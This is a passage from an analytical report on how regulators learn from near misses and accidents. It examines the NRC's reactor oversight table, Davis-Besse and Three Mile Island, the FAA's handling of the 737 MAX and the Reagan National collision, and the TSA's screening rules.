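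There is no real conflict with the rocket study. Knowledge gained from failure can last longer than knowledge gained from success and still fade.

### Getting more out of one event

Unlike launch companies and airlines, many organizations have had only one accident or none. March and colleagues suggest that an organization with so little history can learn more by examining more aspects of a single event, including how people made the decisions that led up to it, and by seeking several interpretations before settling on one. It can also study events that nearly happened, or construct hypothetical ones. For example, a hospital that has had no fatal drug mix-up can still work out how the pills in the shared room could have killed someone. *Near-Histories and Strategy Emergence*, a 2025 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, applies a related idea to business strategy, arguing that decisions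 that never materialized can still have large consequences.

These methods produce more ideas about what went wrong, but they don't guarantee that any of those ideas is right. Michal Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, explains that after a single accident it can be hard to tell whether the conditions beforehand contributed to it or were a coincidence. Disputes about liability can obscure the causes further. Near misses provide more cases to compare, usually with less at stake in court, but people will hide them if managers use the reports to punish whoever was involved. Aviation's confidential reporting system tries to avoid this by protecting the identities of those who report.

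### What this means for automatic triggers

An automatic trigger can correct for some of these habits by starting an investigation after a near miss even if everyone involved regards the outcome as a success. In the Atlantis case, a rule requiring NASA to suspend flights whenever foam damaged a booster would have forced a review before Columbia flew. The review might still have missed the danger to the wing.

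The trigger still depends on someone noticing the event. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, only 33% of respondents correctly recognized near misses. A rule can help by naming observable events, such as a rejected scan or damage to a booster, so that staff don't have to decide whether something counts as a near miss. It also needs a way to catch events nobody thought to list, since the airlines were weak on unfamiliar categories.

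Once a near miss triggers the rule, someone has to find the cause and tell people who can act on it. Tamuz describes hospital pharmacists who carefully recorded the prescribing errors they caught by calling doctors to check. But the pharmacy did not report the pattern to the doctors or the people who trained them, so the doctors could keep making the same mistakes even as the pharmacists caught them.

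## Nuclear power: a table that sets the regulator's response

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors. Since April 2000 it has used a table called the Action Matrix, part of its Reactor Oversight Process, to decide how closely to watch each one. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that the process replaced a system many considered inconsistent, subjective and opaque. Every site receives routine baseline inspections, about 2,000 hours a year when King wrote, and has at least two resident inspectors. The table determines what the NRC does beyond this baseline.

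### From colors to columns

The table has two kinds of input. Plant operators report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and NRC inspectors add findings about anything the operator did wrong. Each input gets a color: Green for very low safety significance, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. For many findings about reactor equipment, analysts estimate how much the problem raised the yearly chance of core damage, so a finding can be serious even if the problem has not yet led to an incident. White has traditionally started at an increase of one in a million, Yellow at one in 100,000 and Red at one in 10,000.

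The colors determine the plant's column in the table. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual, gives the current criteria, which date from May 2026.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green inputs, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Baseline inspection |
| 2 | Any other White inputs | The operator analyzes the causes, and the NRC inspects that analysis |
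| 3 | One Yellow input | A broader inspection, which also asks how far the problem extends and whether the plant's safety culture contributed |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow inputs, or one Red | An in-depth inspection, an outside assessment of safety culture, written commitments and a meeting with the commissioners |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | A shutdown order |

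Placement in the first four columns is close to automatic. Even if an operator appeals a finding's color, the finding counts until the staff changes it. Placement in Column 5 depends on judgment, and so do most of the penalties available in Column 4. The table mainly triggers investigations, which are a suitable response to a warning that may be a false alarm.

Officials can change the response the table prescribes, but they can't change the column a plant falls in. A regional office that considers the response too strong or too weak can request a deviation. The NRC's executive director must approve the deviation and inform the commissioners. According to the manual, deviations are only for rare cases.

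The reset condition is a successful inspection. Until the NRC dropped the minimum in 2023, an inspection finding also had to count for at least four quarters. If an indicator returns to Green before the plant passes inspection, perhaps by chance, the NRC continues the extra oversight by opening a substitute finding of the indicator's previous color, which stays open until inspectors are satisfied. Leaving Column 4 is harder. The operator must fulfill its written commitments and show sustained improvement, which the manual expects to take more than several quarters, and the NRC can keep some extra oversight for another two years.

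### Pilgrim's route through the table

In 2013, for example, unplanned shutdowns turned two indicators White at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. Both belonged to the same "cornerstone", one of seven areas of safety that the NRC assesses. Under the criteria at the time, which have since changed, two White indicators in one cornerstone were enough to put a plant in Column 3.

In January 2015 a snowstorm cut the plant's outside power, and a safety relief valve failed to open when operators needed it. Inspectors concluded that another valve had failed for a similar reason after a storm in February 2013, and that the owner, Entergy, had not recognized and corrected the fault. This finding was also White, but because the earlier problems were still open, the NRC moved Pilgrim to Column 4 in September 2015. The plant stayed there until March 2019, when it returned to Column 1. Entergy closed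 it permanently that May, having announced the closure in 2015 for economic reasons.

Three low-significance inputs led the NRC to examine how staff across the plant found and fixed problems. That examination targeted the underlying weakness, since the second valve failure would probably not have happened if staff had understood the first. The closure makes it impossible to know whether the improvement would have lasted.

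### Davis-Besse: Green until the hole appeared

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked from a cracked tube and eaten through more than six inches of steel. At that spot, only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's pressure. The lining wasn't designed to do this, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

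From the introduction of the color system until the discovery, Davis-Besse had received only Green ratings. One indicator measured coolant leakage, but the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, later estimated the critical leak at about 0.025 gallons a minute. The permitted limit for unidentified leakage was one gallon a minute, 40 times as much. That limit dated from 1973 and reflected what instruments could then measure rather than how much leakage was safe.

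The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes other signs. Boric acid from the cooling water clogged the air coolers in the reactor building, and workers cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. They blamed a modified relief valve, but after they reversed the modification, the coolers needed cleaning 11 more times. Workers used to replace the filters in the radiation monitors monthly, but now they sometimes had to do it daily, and in 1999 a laboratory found rust on the filters. NRC inspectors and a regional supervisor knew about many of these symptoms, but nobody connected them. In the spring of 2000 the senior resident inspector learned of acid deposits on the vessel lid and did not tell his supervisor.

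The plant's good reputation made this easier to miss. GAO found that plants regarded as good performers received much less attention in assessment meetings, while the regional office was short of staff and busy with plants that had known problems. Any system that directs inspectors toward flagged plants saves effort where the flags are accurate, but it also makes inspectors less likely to discover that a plant is wrongly rated Green.

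The NRC also had a more specific warning from the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tube in the spring of 2001. The NRC asked similar plants to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff prepared a shutdown order, then accepted a compromise date of February 16. GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for such a decision and had borrowed rules meant for license changes. The NRC's risk estimate was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. No automatic rule covered the case, so FirstEnergy's plant kept running by default.

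According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, the task force concluded that the damage was preventable and made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two. By 2004 the NRC had ordered more extensive examinations of vessel lids and trained its inspectors to recognize acid corrosion. But GAO reported that the NRC had no plans to address three wider weaknesses: how it spotted early signs of decline, how it decided whether to shut a plant down, and how it checked that the lessons of earlier incidents had been applied. The NRC disagreed that it needed new ways to spot problems early or guidance on shutdowns.

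The NRC's first response therefore guarded well against another corroded lid, but less well against other problems that inspectors might see but not understand. It went somewhat further in 2006, when it revised the Action Matrix to give more weight to safety culture, which neither its inspections nor its indicators had directly assessed before. It had allowed Davis-Besse to restart in March 2004 on condition that outsiders assess the plant's safety culture every year for five years. In 2009 the NRC was satisfied that FirstEnergy had fixed the organizational problems.

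### The same plant in 1977

Davis-Besse had already had one of the most important near misses in the history of nuclear power. On September 24, 1977, an interruption in the water supply to its steam generators caused pressure to rise, and a relief valve opened and stuck. Cooling water escaped, but the operators wrongly concluded from a gauge that the system had too much water, so they shut off the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they realized the valve was open and isolated it. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the core was unharmed.

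On March 28, 1979, much the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. This reactor was near full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, traced what had happened to the warning. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, had understood that the operators' mistake could be disastrous at higher power. In February 1978 he urged the company to tell its customers when it was safe to stop emergency cooling. Another department worried about side effects and asked for a further review. The question was still unresolved when the accident happened. The NRC had also investigated the 1977 event but did not warn other plants about the operators' mistake. Both organizations had treated the event largely as an equipment fault at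 one plant, which the plant had repaired.

In 1978 GAO recommended that the NRC analyze operating experience systematically and send the results to the industry. The NRC created an office to do this but abolished it in 1999 to save money and effort, giving its duties to other offices. In 2000 the NRC dropped its rarely used procedure for inspecting corrosion control. The same year, Davis-Besse disbanded an engineering group formed after another cooling failure in 1985. The plant and its regulator therefore both gave up safeguards prompted by earlier events while the lid was corroding. GAO suggests that closing the NRC office may have made things worse, although nobody can show that the office would have caught the leak.

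### After Three Mile Island

The requirements that followed the 1979 accident varied in scope. One was a direct indication in the control room of whether a relief valve was open, which was cheap and sensible but addressed only the ambiguity that had confused the operators. Broader requirements included new emergency procedures, under which operators were to respond to symptoms such as falling pressure without first working out which accident they were having. Plants also had to put an engineering adviser on each shift, review their control room designs and improve emergency planning. The industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect plants and share experience.

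The cost of all this is hard to estimate. Plants under construction had to change designs partway through, which meant redoing work and paying interest for longer. But costs were already climbing and utilities were already canceling orders before the accident. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes over half of the rise in US construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervision. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Regulation may also have caused some of the indirect expenses, so the study does not settle how much of the overall rise was due to the NRC.

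The benefits are no easier to isolate. American reactors ran at under 60% of capacity around 1980 and at about 90% by the early 2000s, so the new requirements evidently did not prevent them from running well. King reports that the yearly number of "precursors" (events and equipment faults that raise the risk of core damage) fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024. Unplanned reactor shutdowns have run at about half their early level since 2020. Better regulation, better management, new equipment and the closure of some old reactors could all have contributed, though King found the closures made little difference.

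### Did regulation only ever tighten?

Critics of the NRC say it works as a ratchet. The public blames a regulator for an accident but not for a power plant that nobody builds, so each scare adds requirements and no official gains by removing them. The engineer Jack Devanney makes a related argument about the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". If nuclear power becomes cheaper, operators can afford more protection, so more protection starts to look reasonable and the saving disappears.

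The history of the oversight program does not fit this charge well. The NRC dropped an inspection procedure in 2000, raised the threshold for Column 3 from two Whites to three in 2015 and abolished the four-quarter minimum in 2023. At Davis-Besse, the problem was too little curiosity rather than too many rules. The charge is stronger for design requirements. The NRC can cut inspection hours with a vote and a new manual, but a physical safety system stays in the plant and its license unless someone pays for the analysis needed to remove it. The principle Devanney attacks also lasted for decades. The NRC did not propose removing the requirements that implement it until July 2026, according to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

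### The backfit rule and Fukushima

Section 50.109 of the NRC's regulations is meant to restrain the agency from tightening requirements on plants it has already licensed. The agency may generally impose such a new requirement, called a "backfit", only if an analysis shows that it would substantially increase safety and that the benefits justify the costs. The NRC does not have to meet this test or weigh costs if the requirement is needed for "adequate protection" of the public, which is the legal minimum, or brings a plant into compliance with existing requirements.

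The rule makes it harder to tighten requirements but no easier to loosen them, since old requirements don't have to be justified again. It also lets the agency decide what counts as adequate.

In 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down. The disaster showed that the old estimates of risk were doubtful. In March 2012 the NRC issued three orders to American plants. One required all plants to have portable equipment and plans for a long loss of power, and another required reliable vents at reactors with containments similar to Fukushima's. The NRC classified both orders as necessary for adequate protection, so neither had to pass the cost test. The third order required better water gauges in spent fuel pools, and the commissioners exempted it from the backfit rule, so it didn't have to pass the cost test either.

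Later proposals had to go through a cost-benefit review. In 2013 the NRC justified stronger vents as worth their cost, but the commissioners declined to order the filters that their staff had also recommended. The staff's calculations justified the cost of filters only if the commissioners also gave weight to benefits that nobody could quantify. In 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to drop a draft requirement that plants protect their emergency equipment against updated estimates of floods and earthquakes.

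The portable equipment was not tailored too narrowly to tsunamis, because pumps and generators that workers can move into place also help after a fire, an earthquake or a storm. But the 2019 vote weakened the assurance that the equipment would survive the disaster it was needed for.

### Loosening the table in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to overhaul its rules and to revise the Reactor Oversight Process "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The 2024 ADVANCE Act had already directed the agency to look for efficiencies. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) proposed two changes to the table's criteria. The commissioners approved both in January 2026, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), and the changes entered the manual that May.

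The first removes White findings from the table if the operator identified the problem itself, though inspectors still check the repair. This reduces the penalty for honest reporting. Its success depends on how strictly the NRC defines "identified", because under a loose definition an operator could claim credit for finding a fault that was about to become obvious anyway.

Under the other change, a plant can collect any number of White inputs and stay in Column 2, whereas three in one cornerstone previously put it in Column 3. Gavrilas argues that White inputs are of limited significance and that no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating them since 2015. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the NRC raised the threshold in December 2015, which made such moves less likely, and operators who knew about the threshold had a reason to fix problems before reaching it. None of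 the inputs that took Pilgrim to Column 4 was Yellow or Red, so under the 2026 criteria they would have left it in Column 2, with a narrower inspection of each problem.

In March 2026 the commissioners also approved cuts to baseline inspection. Together with related changes, these reduce direct inspection by 38%, the largest change since the process began. ANS's *NRC adopts ROP updates* quotes NRC Chairman Ho Nieh as saying they "right-size our oversight program". The justification is the long decline in precursors, shutdowns and serious findings. Precursors are a better guide than accidents, which are much rarer. But King acknowledges a slight recent rise in shutdowns and attributes part of the fall in findings to changed thresholds for security. An industry-wide average also would not have identified Davis-Besse. Fewer inspection hours will also make a future decline in findings harder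 to interpret.

The decision does allow for a return to more inspection "if a significant decline in safety performance is observed" (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*), but it sets no numerical threshold for such a decline and no deadline for responding. Although a table still determines when oversight of an individual plant tightens, restoring the inspections whose findings go into that table would require a new NRC decision. The commissioners ordered a review of the cumulative effects, due within two years of the final rules under the executive order, some of which have yet to be issued. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed a broad revision of reactor licensing and oversight that would cover existing plants. A week later, the letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee questioned whether the agency had adequately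 evaluated the combined effect of its 27 rulemakings and its changes to oversight.

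## Aviation: safety orders after crashes, and close calls that triggered nothing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, has no equivalent of the NRC's table. Its main tool for dealing with a dangerous aircraft is the airworthiness directive, an order that binds everyone who operates that type of aircraft. Officials decide whether a directive is needed, and no number of incidents obliges them to issue one.

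### How an airworthiness directive works

Under Part 39 of its regulations, the FAA issues a directive when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. This covers a wing design that tends to crack, but not a botched repair to one wing. The FAA can make this finding before anyone has been hurt.

The directive tells operators what to do and by when. They may have to inspect a part, replace it, change the flight manual or stop flying. Normally the FAA publishes a proposal and takes comments first. If the danger is too urgent for that, the FAA can send an emergency directive to the known owners and operators, who must obey it once they receive it. Each flight in breach of a directive is a separate violation. Foreign regulators usually adopt the directives of the country where the aircraft was designed.

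Directives do not expire, but many set a condition for ending the extra work they require. For example, an airline may have to inspect a bracket every 500 flights until it installs a stronger one. Removing the fault is a better test for ending the inspections than a period without incidents. An operator can also ask the FAA to approve a different fix. Otherwise the directive stands until the FAA replaces or withdraws it.

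The FAA has sometimes used this power after near misses. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked Boeing 787 in Boston, and nine days later a smoking battery forced another 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. Nobody died, but the FAA issued an emergency directive grounding the American 787s. It let them fly again that spring with a redesigned battery system that included a steel enclosure to vent smoke outside the plane. Investigators still did not know why the batteries had overheated, but the enclosure was meant to contain a fire whatever the cause.

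### The 737 MAX between two crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. On October 28, 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. With help from an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. The captain's maintenance entry did not mention that they had switched it off. The next day, another crew took off in the same plane with the same fault and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

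FlightGlobal reports that the FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7. The agency warned that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements, and gave airlines three days to update the flight manual with instructions for handling them. The directive did not mention MCAS, which many pilots had never heard of. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure discussed this omission in its final report on the plane.

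In December the FAA completed an analysis of the remaining risk, which projected that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, or one every two or three years, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the agency had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds, despite a "cacophony" of alarms. The planes were still flying in March 2019, when MCAS pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX after another sensor failure and the plane crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second one.

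The first response had treated the Lion Air crash mainly as a problem of pilot reactions. Boeing was working on new software, but until it arrived the crew was the only safeguard against a single bad sensor. According to the preliminary investigation, the Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor. By then the plane was flying so fast that they could not move the controls by hand, and they apparently switched the motor back on.

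FAA head Steve Dickson later defended the agency's decision not to ground the planes in December, saying it had believed the directive was enough, Aerospace America reports. The FAA issues hundreds of directives in a typical year and cannot ground every aircraft that receives one. But to issue this one, it had to find that the danger was likely to exist in other planes of the type. It was still uncertain whether crews would cope. So far, one crew had managed with a third pilot's help and another had crashed. If crews failed only once in 100 times, the chance of exactly one failure in two encounters was about 2%.

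This was a good reason to test the FAA's figure on ordinary crews in simulators before relying on it. It does not refute the figure, because later crews would have a warning that the first two lacked. According to the House committee's report, a Boeing pilot in a simulator test took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result "catastrophic".

If the 15 projected crashes came from the one crew in 100 that failed, the analysis implied about 1,500 malfunctions, and a crew failure rate of one in ten would have meant 150 crashes. Even the official projection of one crash every two or three years meant a 28% to 39% chance of at least one crash in an average year. The immediate risk was lower because the fleet was still small in 2018, but the FAA's design standards require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of a fleet.

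A preset rule could have grounded the MAX in November. Such a rule might ground an aircraft type after a fatal crash if the suspected cause is a design fault shared by the fleet and the only remaining protection is a crew response that nobody has tested. It would sometimes ground planes that crews could have handled, but those groundings could be short if they ended once a simulator trial showed that crews could manage the fault.

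The FAA lifted the real grounding in November 2020, after 20 months. It required new pilot training and software that compares two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. These changes corrected the weakness. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's risk assessments. The Columbian reports that the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel.

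### What pilots report, and what the counts leave out

Most close calls in the air involve no fault in the aircraft, so they lead to no directive. Officials often learn of them only if someone reports them. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, sponsored by the FAA, to collect such reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts screen the reports, warn the relevant authorities of urgent hazards, remove identifying details and publish many in a searchable database.

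NASA runs the system because people are reluctant to confess to the agency that can suspend their license. FAA regulations bar the agency from using the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will generally also waive the penalty for someone who reported the event within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person had not committed another in the previous five years. The waiver gives people a selfish reason to report their own mistakes, although the FAA can still record the violation.

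It also distorts the count, because a pilot who may have broken a rule has more reason to file a report than one who saw somebody else break one. The total is only a minimum and, as with other near-miss counts, a rise may just mean better reporting.

Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington, shows how far such counts can diverge. An airliner and an Army helicopter collided there on January 29, 2025, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, then searched several reporting systems for earlier close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives these results:

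| Reporting system | Period | Reports | Reports per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 – August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss system | October 2019 – February 2025 | 0 | 0 |

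The Army's figure of zero is the most misleading, because military flights made up 79% of helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport. A former safety specialist at the control tower told investigators that managers often discouraged reporting because it made the facility "look bad".

The individual reports were more useful than the totals. In April 2024 an airline pilot reported a cockpit alert for a helicopter about 300 feet below on the approach to the airport. Controllers had given no warning, and the pilot asked for better separation from helicopters flying along the river.

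### A helicopter route under a runway approach

The Army helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the eastern bank of the Potomac and passed under the approach to runway 33. Helicopters were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. A helicopter at 200 feet directly above the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent path, and the gap was smaller farther out over the river. The collision took place at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter had probably read about 100 feet too low, an error within its design tolerance.

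The helicopter routes resulted from an earlier near miss. In the 1980s controllers cleared a Boeing 727 and a helicopter to take off from the airport at about the same time, on paths that crossed. The 727's captain braked and stopped about 130 feet from the river. The NTSB recommended a chart of helicopter routes, and the FAA published one in 1986. The chart gave helicopters predictable paths, but the FAA did not design the routes to keep helicopters apart from airplanes. FAA rules required an annual review of the chart, but the agency could not produce records of any review.

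In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway. NTSB investigators found no record of the proposal or any answer, though one member of the group recalled hearing that the route had to stay for government continuity or security reasons. The group later asked the FAA to mark three danger spots on the chart, including the one where the 2025 collision would happen. The FAA's charting office refused because its specifications reserved "hotspots" for hazards on the ground.

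Visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it, usually kept the aircraft apart. Runway 33 handled only about 7% of landings when traffic was arriving from the south, and controllers often told helicopters to wait. One experienced Army pilot had flown Route 4 about 200 times and met traffic for runway 33 fewer than ten times. A conflict had "never even crossed his mind". On the night of the accident, the helicopter crew twice said they could see the airliner, but they were probably looking at a different plane.

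### Who had the data

After the collision, an FAA data-sharing program gave investigators radar-based figures on 944,179 takeoffs and landings by commercial aircraft. Between October 2021 and December 2024, an airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these events, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. (The number of pilot reports is also 85, by coincidence.) The NTSB's table lists the 85 events as 0.004% of operations, but its counts work out to 0.009%, or about one in 11,000.

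Not all of these events were near misses. Radar does not show whether the pilots could see each other and were keeping a safe distance, and a nautical mile can be enough. Radar also does not show whether only chance prevented a collision, which is what "critical" means in the FAA's separate grades for near collisions, as given by the Bureau of Transportation Statistics.

The FAA held most of the data but had not routinely added them up. It used one of its radar systems mainly to study efficiency. Its national safety analyses combined all the traffic at each airport, which hid the problem with helicopters. The airline whose plane crashed had no access to the radar figures. The Army neither took part in the data-sharing program nor monitored its helicopters' flight data for safety. In a later analysis, 260 of 523 flights on the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at some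 point.

No one routinely told helicopter operators when their aircraft had set off a collision warning in an airliner, either. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

The one automatic trigger was FAA software that scored encounters between aircraft and sent those that crossed a risk threshold to human reviewers. From June 2022 to May 2025 it sent them 874 reports for the area around the airport, about 24 a month. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether someone had broken a regulation, and pilots using visual separation can pass very close without breaking one. In 2022 the FAA also introduced a process for finding patterns across many encounters, but stopped using it after three months to revise it.

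### Would a preset count have helped?

A threshold based on comparison with other airports would not have flagged Reagan National. Airliners carry a system that orders pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens, and Reagan National had 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. It ranked 114th of 257 airports. But the system gives no such orders to descending planes below 900 feet, so it gave none where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33.

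The broad radar count would not have worked well either, because it averaged 390 events a month, most of them probably harmless. The 85 very close events are more promising. They averaged 2.2 a month, so a rule requiring a route review after ten of them would probably have triggered one within five months, in early 2022, almost three years before the collision.

A rule triggered by a sudden increase would have been less reliable. If very close events occurred independently and at a constant rate, a rule that fired whenever a month had five or more of them would have fired by chance in about 7% of months. The probability of its firing at least once in the 39 months would have been 94%, even with no rise in the danger. The problem with Route 4 was that the danger had been too high for years.

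Analysts applied these limits of 1,500 and 200 feet only after the crash, which leaves the limits open to objection. But the FAA already had an official definition of a near midair collision, which includes incidents where a collision was possible because two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. Its radar data show an average of 5.6 encounters a month within that distance on Routes 1 and 4 from 2018 onward. Counting encounters under the existing definition would have triggered the rule even sooner.

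The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If each very close event had closed the route, the FAA would have closed it 85 times in just over three years, disrupting medical flights and police work. A review of the route takes only staff time. The United States has nine helicopter route charts, so even if every chart had crossed the threshold, the number of reviews would have been manageable. The FAA did audit every chart in 2025.

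A review alone might not have changed much, since the controllers' working group had already identified the danger and proposed a remedy. The rule would have needed to set a fixed date by which a named official had to either move the route or publish the reasons for keeping it. It could also have taken effect when too many flights exceeded the altitude limit. When half the flights on a route exceed a limit, a safeguard is plainly failing, and officials can act without waiting for close calls to add up.

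### The rules that followed

The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport immediately after the collision. In March 2025 the NTSB urged it to close the part of Route 4 near the airport whenever planes were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. The FAA removed that part of the route altogether. The FAA's *Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA)* (2026), a rule that took effect on January 23, 2026, made the restrictions permanent. It allows only essential flights, such as medical rescues, active police work and transport of the president. Training flights like the one in the accident no longer qualify. During an essential flight, controllers must keep airplanes out of the area.

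Mixed traffic remained dangerous after the route closed. On May 1, 2025, a Black Hawk landing at the Pentagon and an airliner came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other, northwest of the airport and away from Route 4, according to FOX 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*. Other measures do more to address the underlying weakness. The Department of Transportation says the FAA has ended visual separation within five nautical miles of the airport, and the FAA now requires nearly all aircraft there to broadcast their position.

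The NTSB had urged the FAA since 2008 to require cockpit receivers for those broadcasts. In November 2024, less than three months before the collision, the FAA told the NTSB that its existing requirements were adequate. At the NTSB's hearing after the collision, an FAA official said that the agency supported requiring receivers wherever aircraft must broadcast.

Congress has had more trouble agreeing on this. The ROTOR Act, which would tighten the requirements for aircraft to broadcast and receive positions, passed the Senate in December 2025. It then won 264 votes to 133 in the House, where one member switching from no to yes would have given it the two-thirds it needed, according to The Lobby News' *ROTOR Act*. The House passed a rival bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026, according to Congress Docket. Among other things, that bill would require the FAA to promptly notify everyone involved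 in certain near misses and to reassess the helicopter routes around the airport, JustHelicopters reports.

The NTSB has also asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, which would let anyone see where they are common. But the recommendation does not set a number of encounters at which the FAA would have to act.

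## Airport screening: shoes, liquids and the last failed attack

Airport security is a harder case than aircraft design because terrorists can change their behavior in response to a new safety rule. It is also the example people usually give of rules that guard only against the last attack. Three failed plots between 2001 and 2009 were near misses, and each led to tighter rules at American checkpoints.

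### Three plots and the rules that followed

On December 22, 2001, Richard Reid tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. He had trouble lighting the fuse, and passengers and crew overpowered him. The next day the FAA ordered airlines to add random shoe inspections, according to a chronology by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress had created a month earlier to take over passenger screening. The TSA and airlines also asked passengers to take off their shoes but did not require it (Yamat, 2026, *Nearly 25 years after 9/11, here's how terrorist attacks transformed airport security*).

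On August 10, 2006, British authorities announced that they had stopped a plot to destroy seven transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives. The TSA immediately banned almost all liquids, gels and aerosols from the cabin. AviationPros' *Terror Plot Heightens Security at U.S. Airports* (2006) describes travelers throwing away toothpaste and suntan lotion hours after the ban began.

That same week, the TSA made shoe removal mandatory. Its chronology dates the change to August 10, while Government Technology's *TSA Adjusts Latest Ban Without Compromising Security* (2006) places it in an August 13 announcement that gave efficient screening as a reason. The mandatory rule therefore began more than four and a half years after the shoe bomb, in response to a plot involving drinks bottles.

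Fortune (2025) reports that the total ban on liquids lasted about six weeks and strained the airlines' baggage systems. On September 25 the TSA announced the "3-1-1" rule to replace the ban. Each traveler could bring containers of up to three ounces (now 3.4 ounces, or 100 milliliters) in a single clear, quart-size bag. A larger bottle was forbidden even if it was half empty. TSA's *Learn What I Can Bring on the Plane* says that explosives tests since August had shown that limited quantities were safe.

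On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to detonate a bomb in his underwear as his plane approached Detroit. The bomb started a fire but did not explode. The metal detectors used at the time could not detect such explosives. The TSA had begun deploying full-body scanners in 2008. It sped up after the attack and had deployed about 500 by the end of 2010, without the public comment process that normally precedes a regulation. In 2011 a federal court ordered it to take public comment, and TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) added the scanners to the agency's regulations. Under the rule, screening may include a scanner, and passengers can generally choose a pat-down instead.

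Officials chose these changes under pressure, without a preset trigger, and the severity did not depend on how close the attackers had come to succeeding. Reid was already in the air with a bomb, yet officials began with random inspections, whereas they began with a total ban after British authorities stopped the liquids plot before anyone boarded a plane. A short ban may have been sensible while officials could not be sure that the police had found every plotter, but that uncertainty does not explain a limit that has lasted 20 years.

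### Did the rules guard only against the last method?

The security technologist Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater" to describe the TSA. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), he says that the most important improvements since the September 11 attacks were stronger cockpit doors and passengers' willingness to fight back, neither of which depends on guessing which weapon a hijacker will carry.

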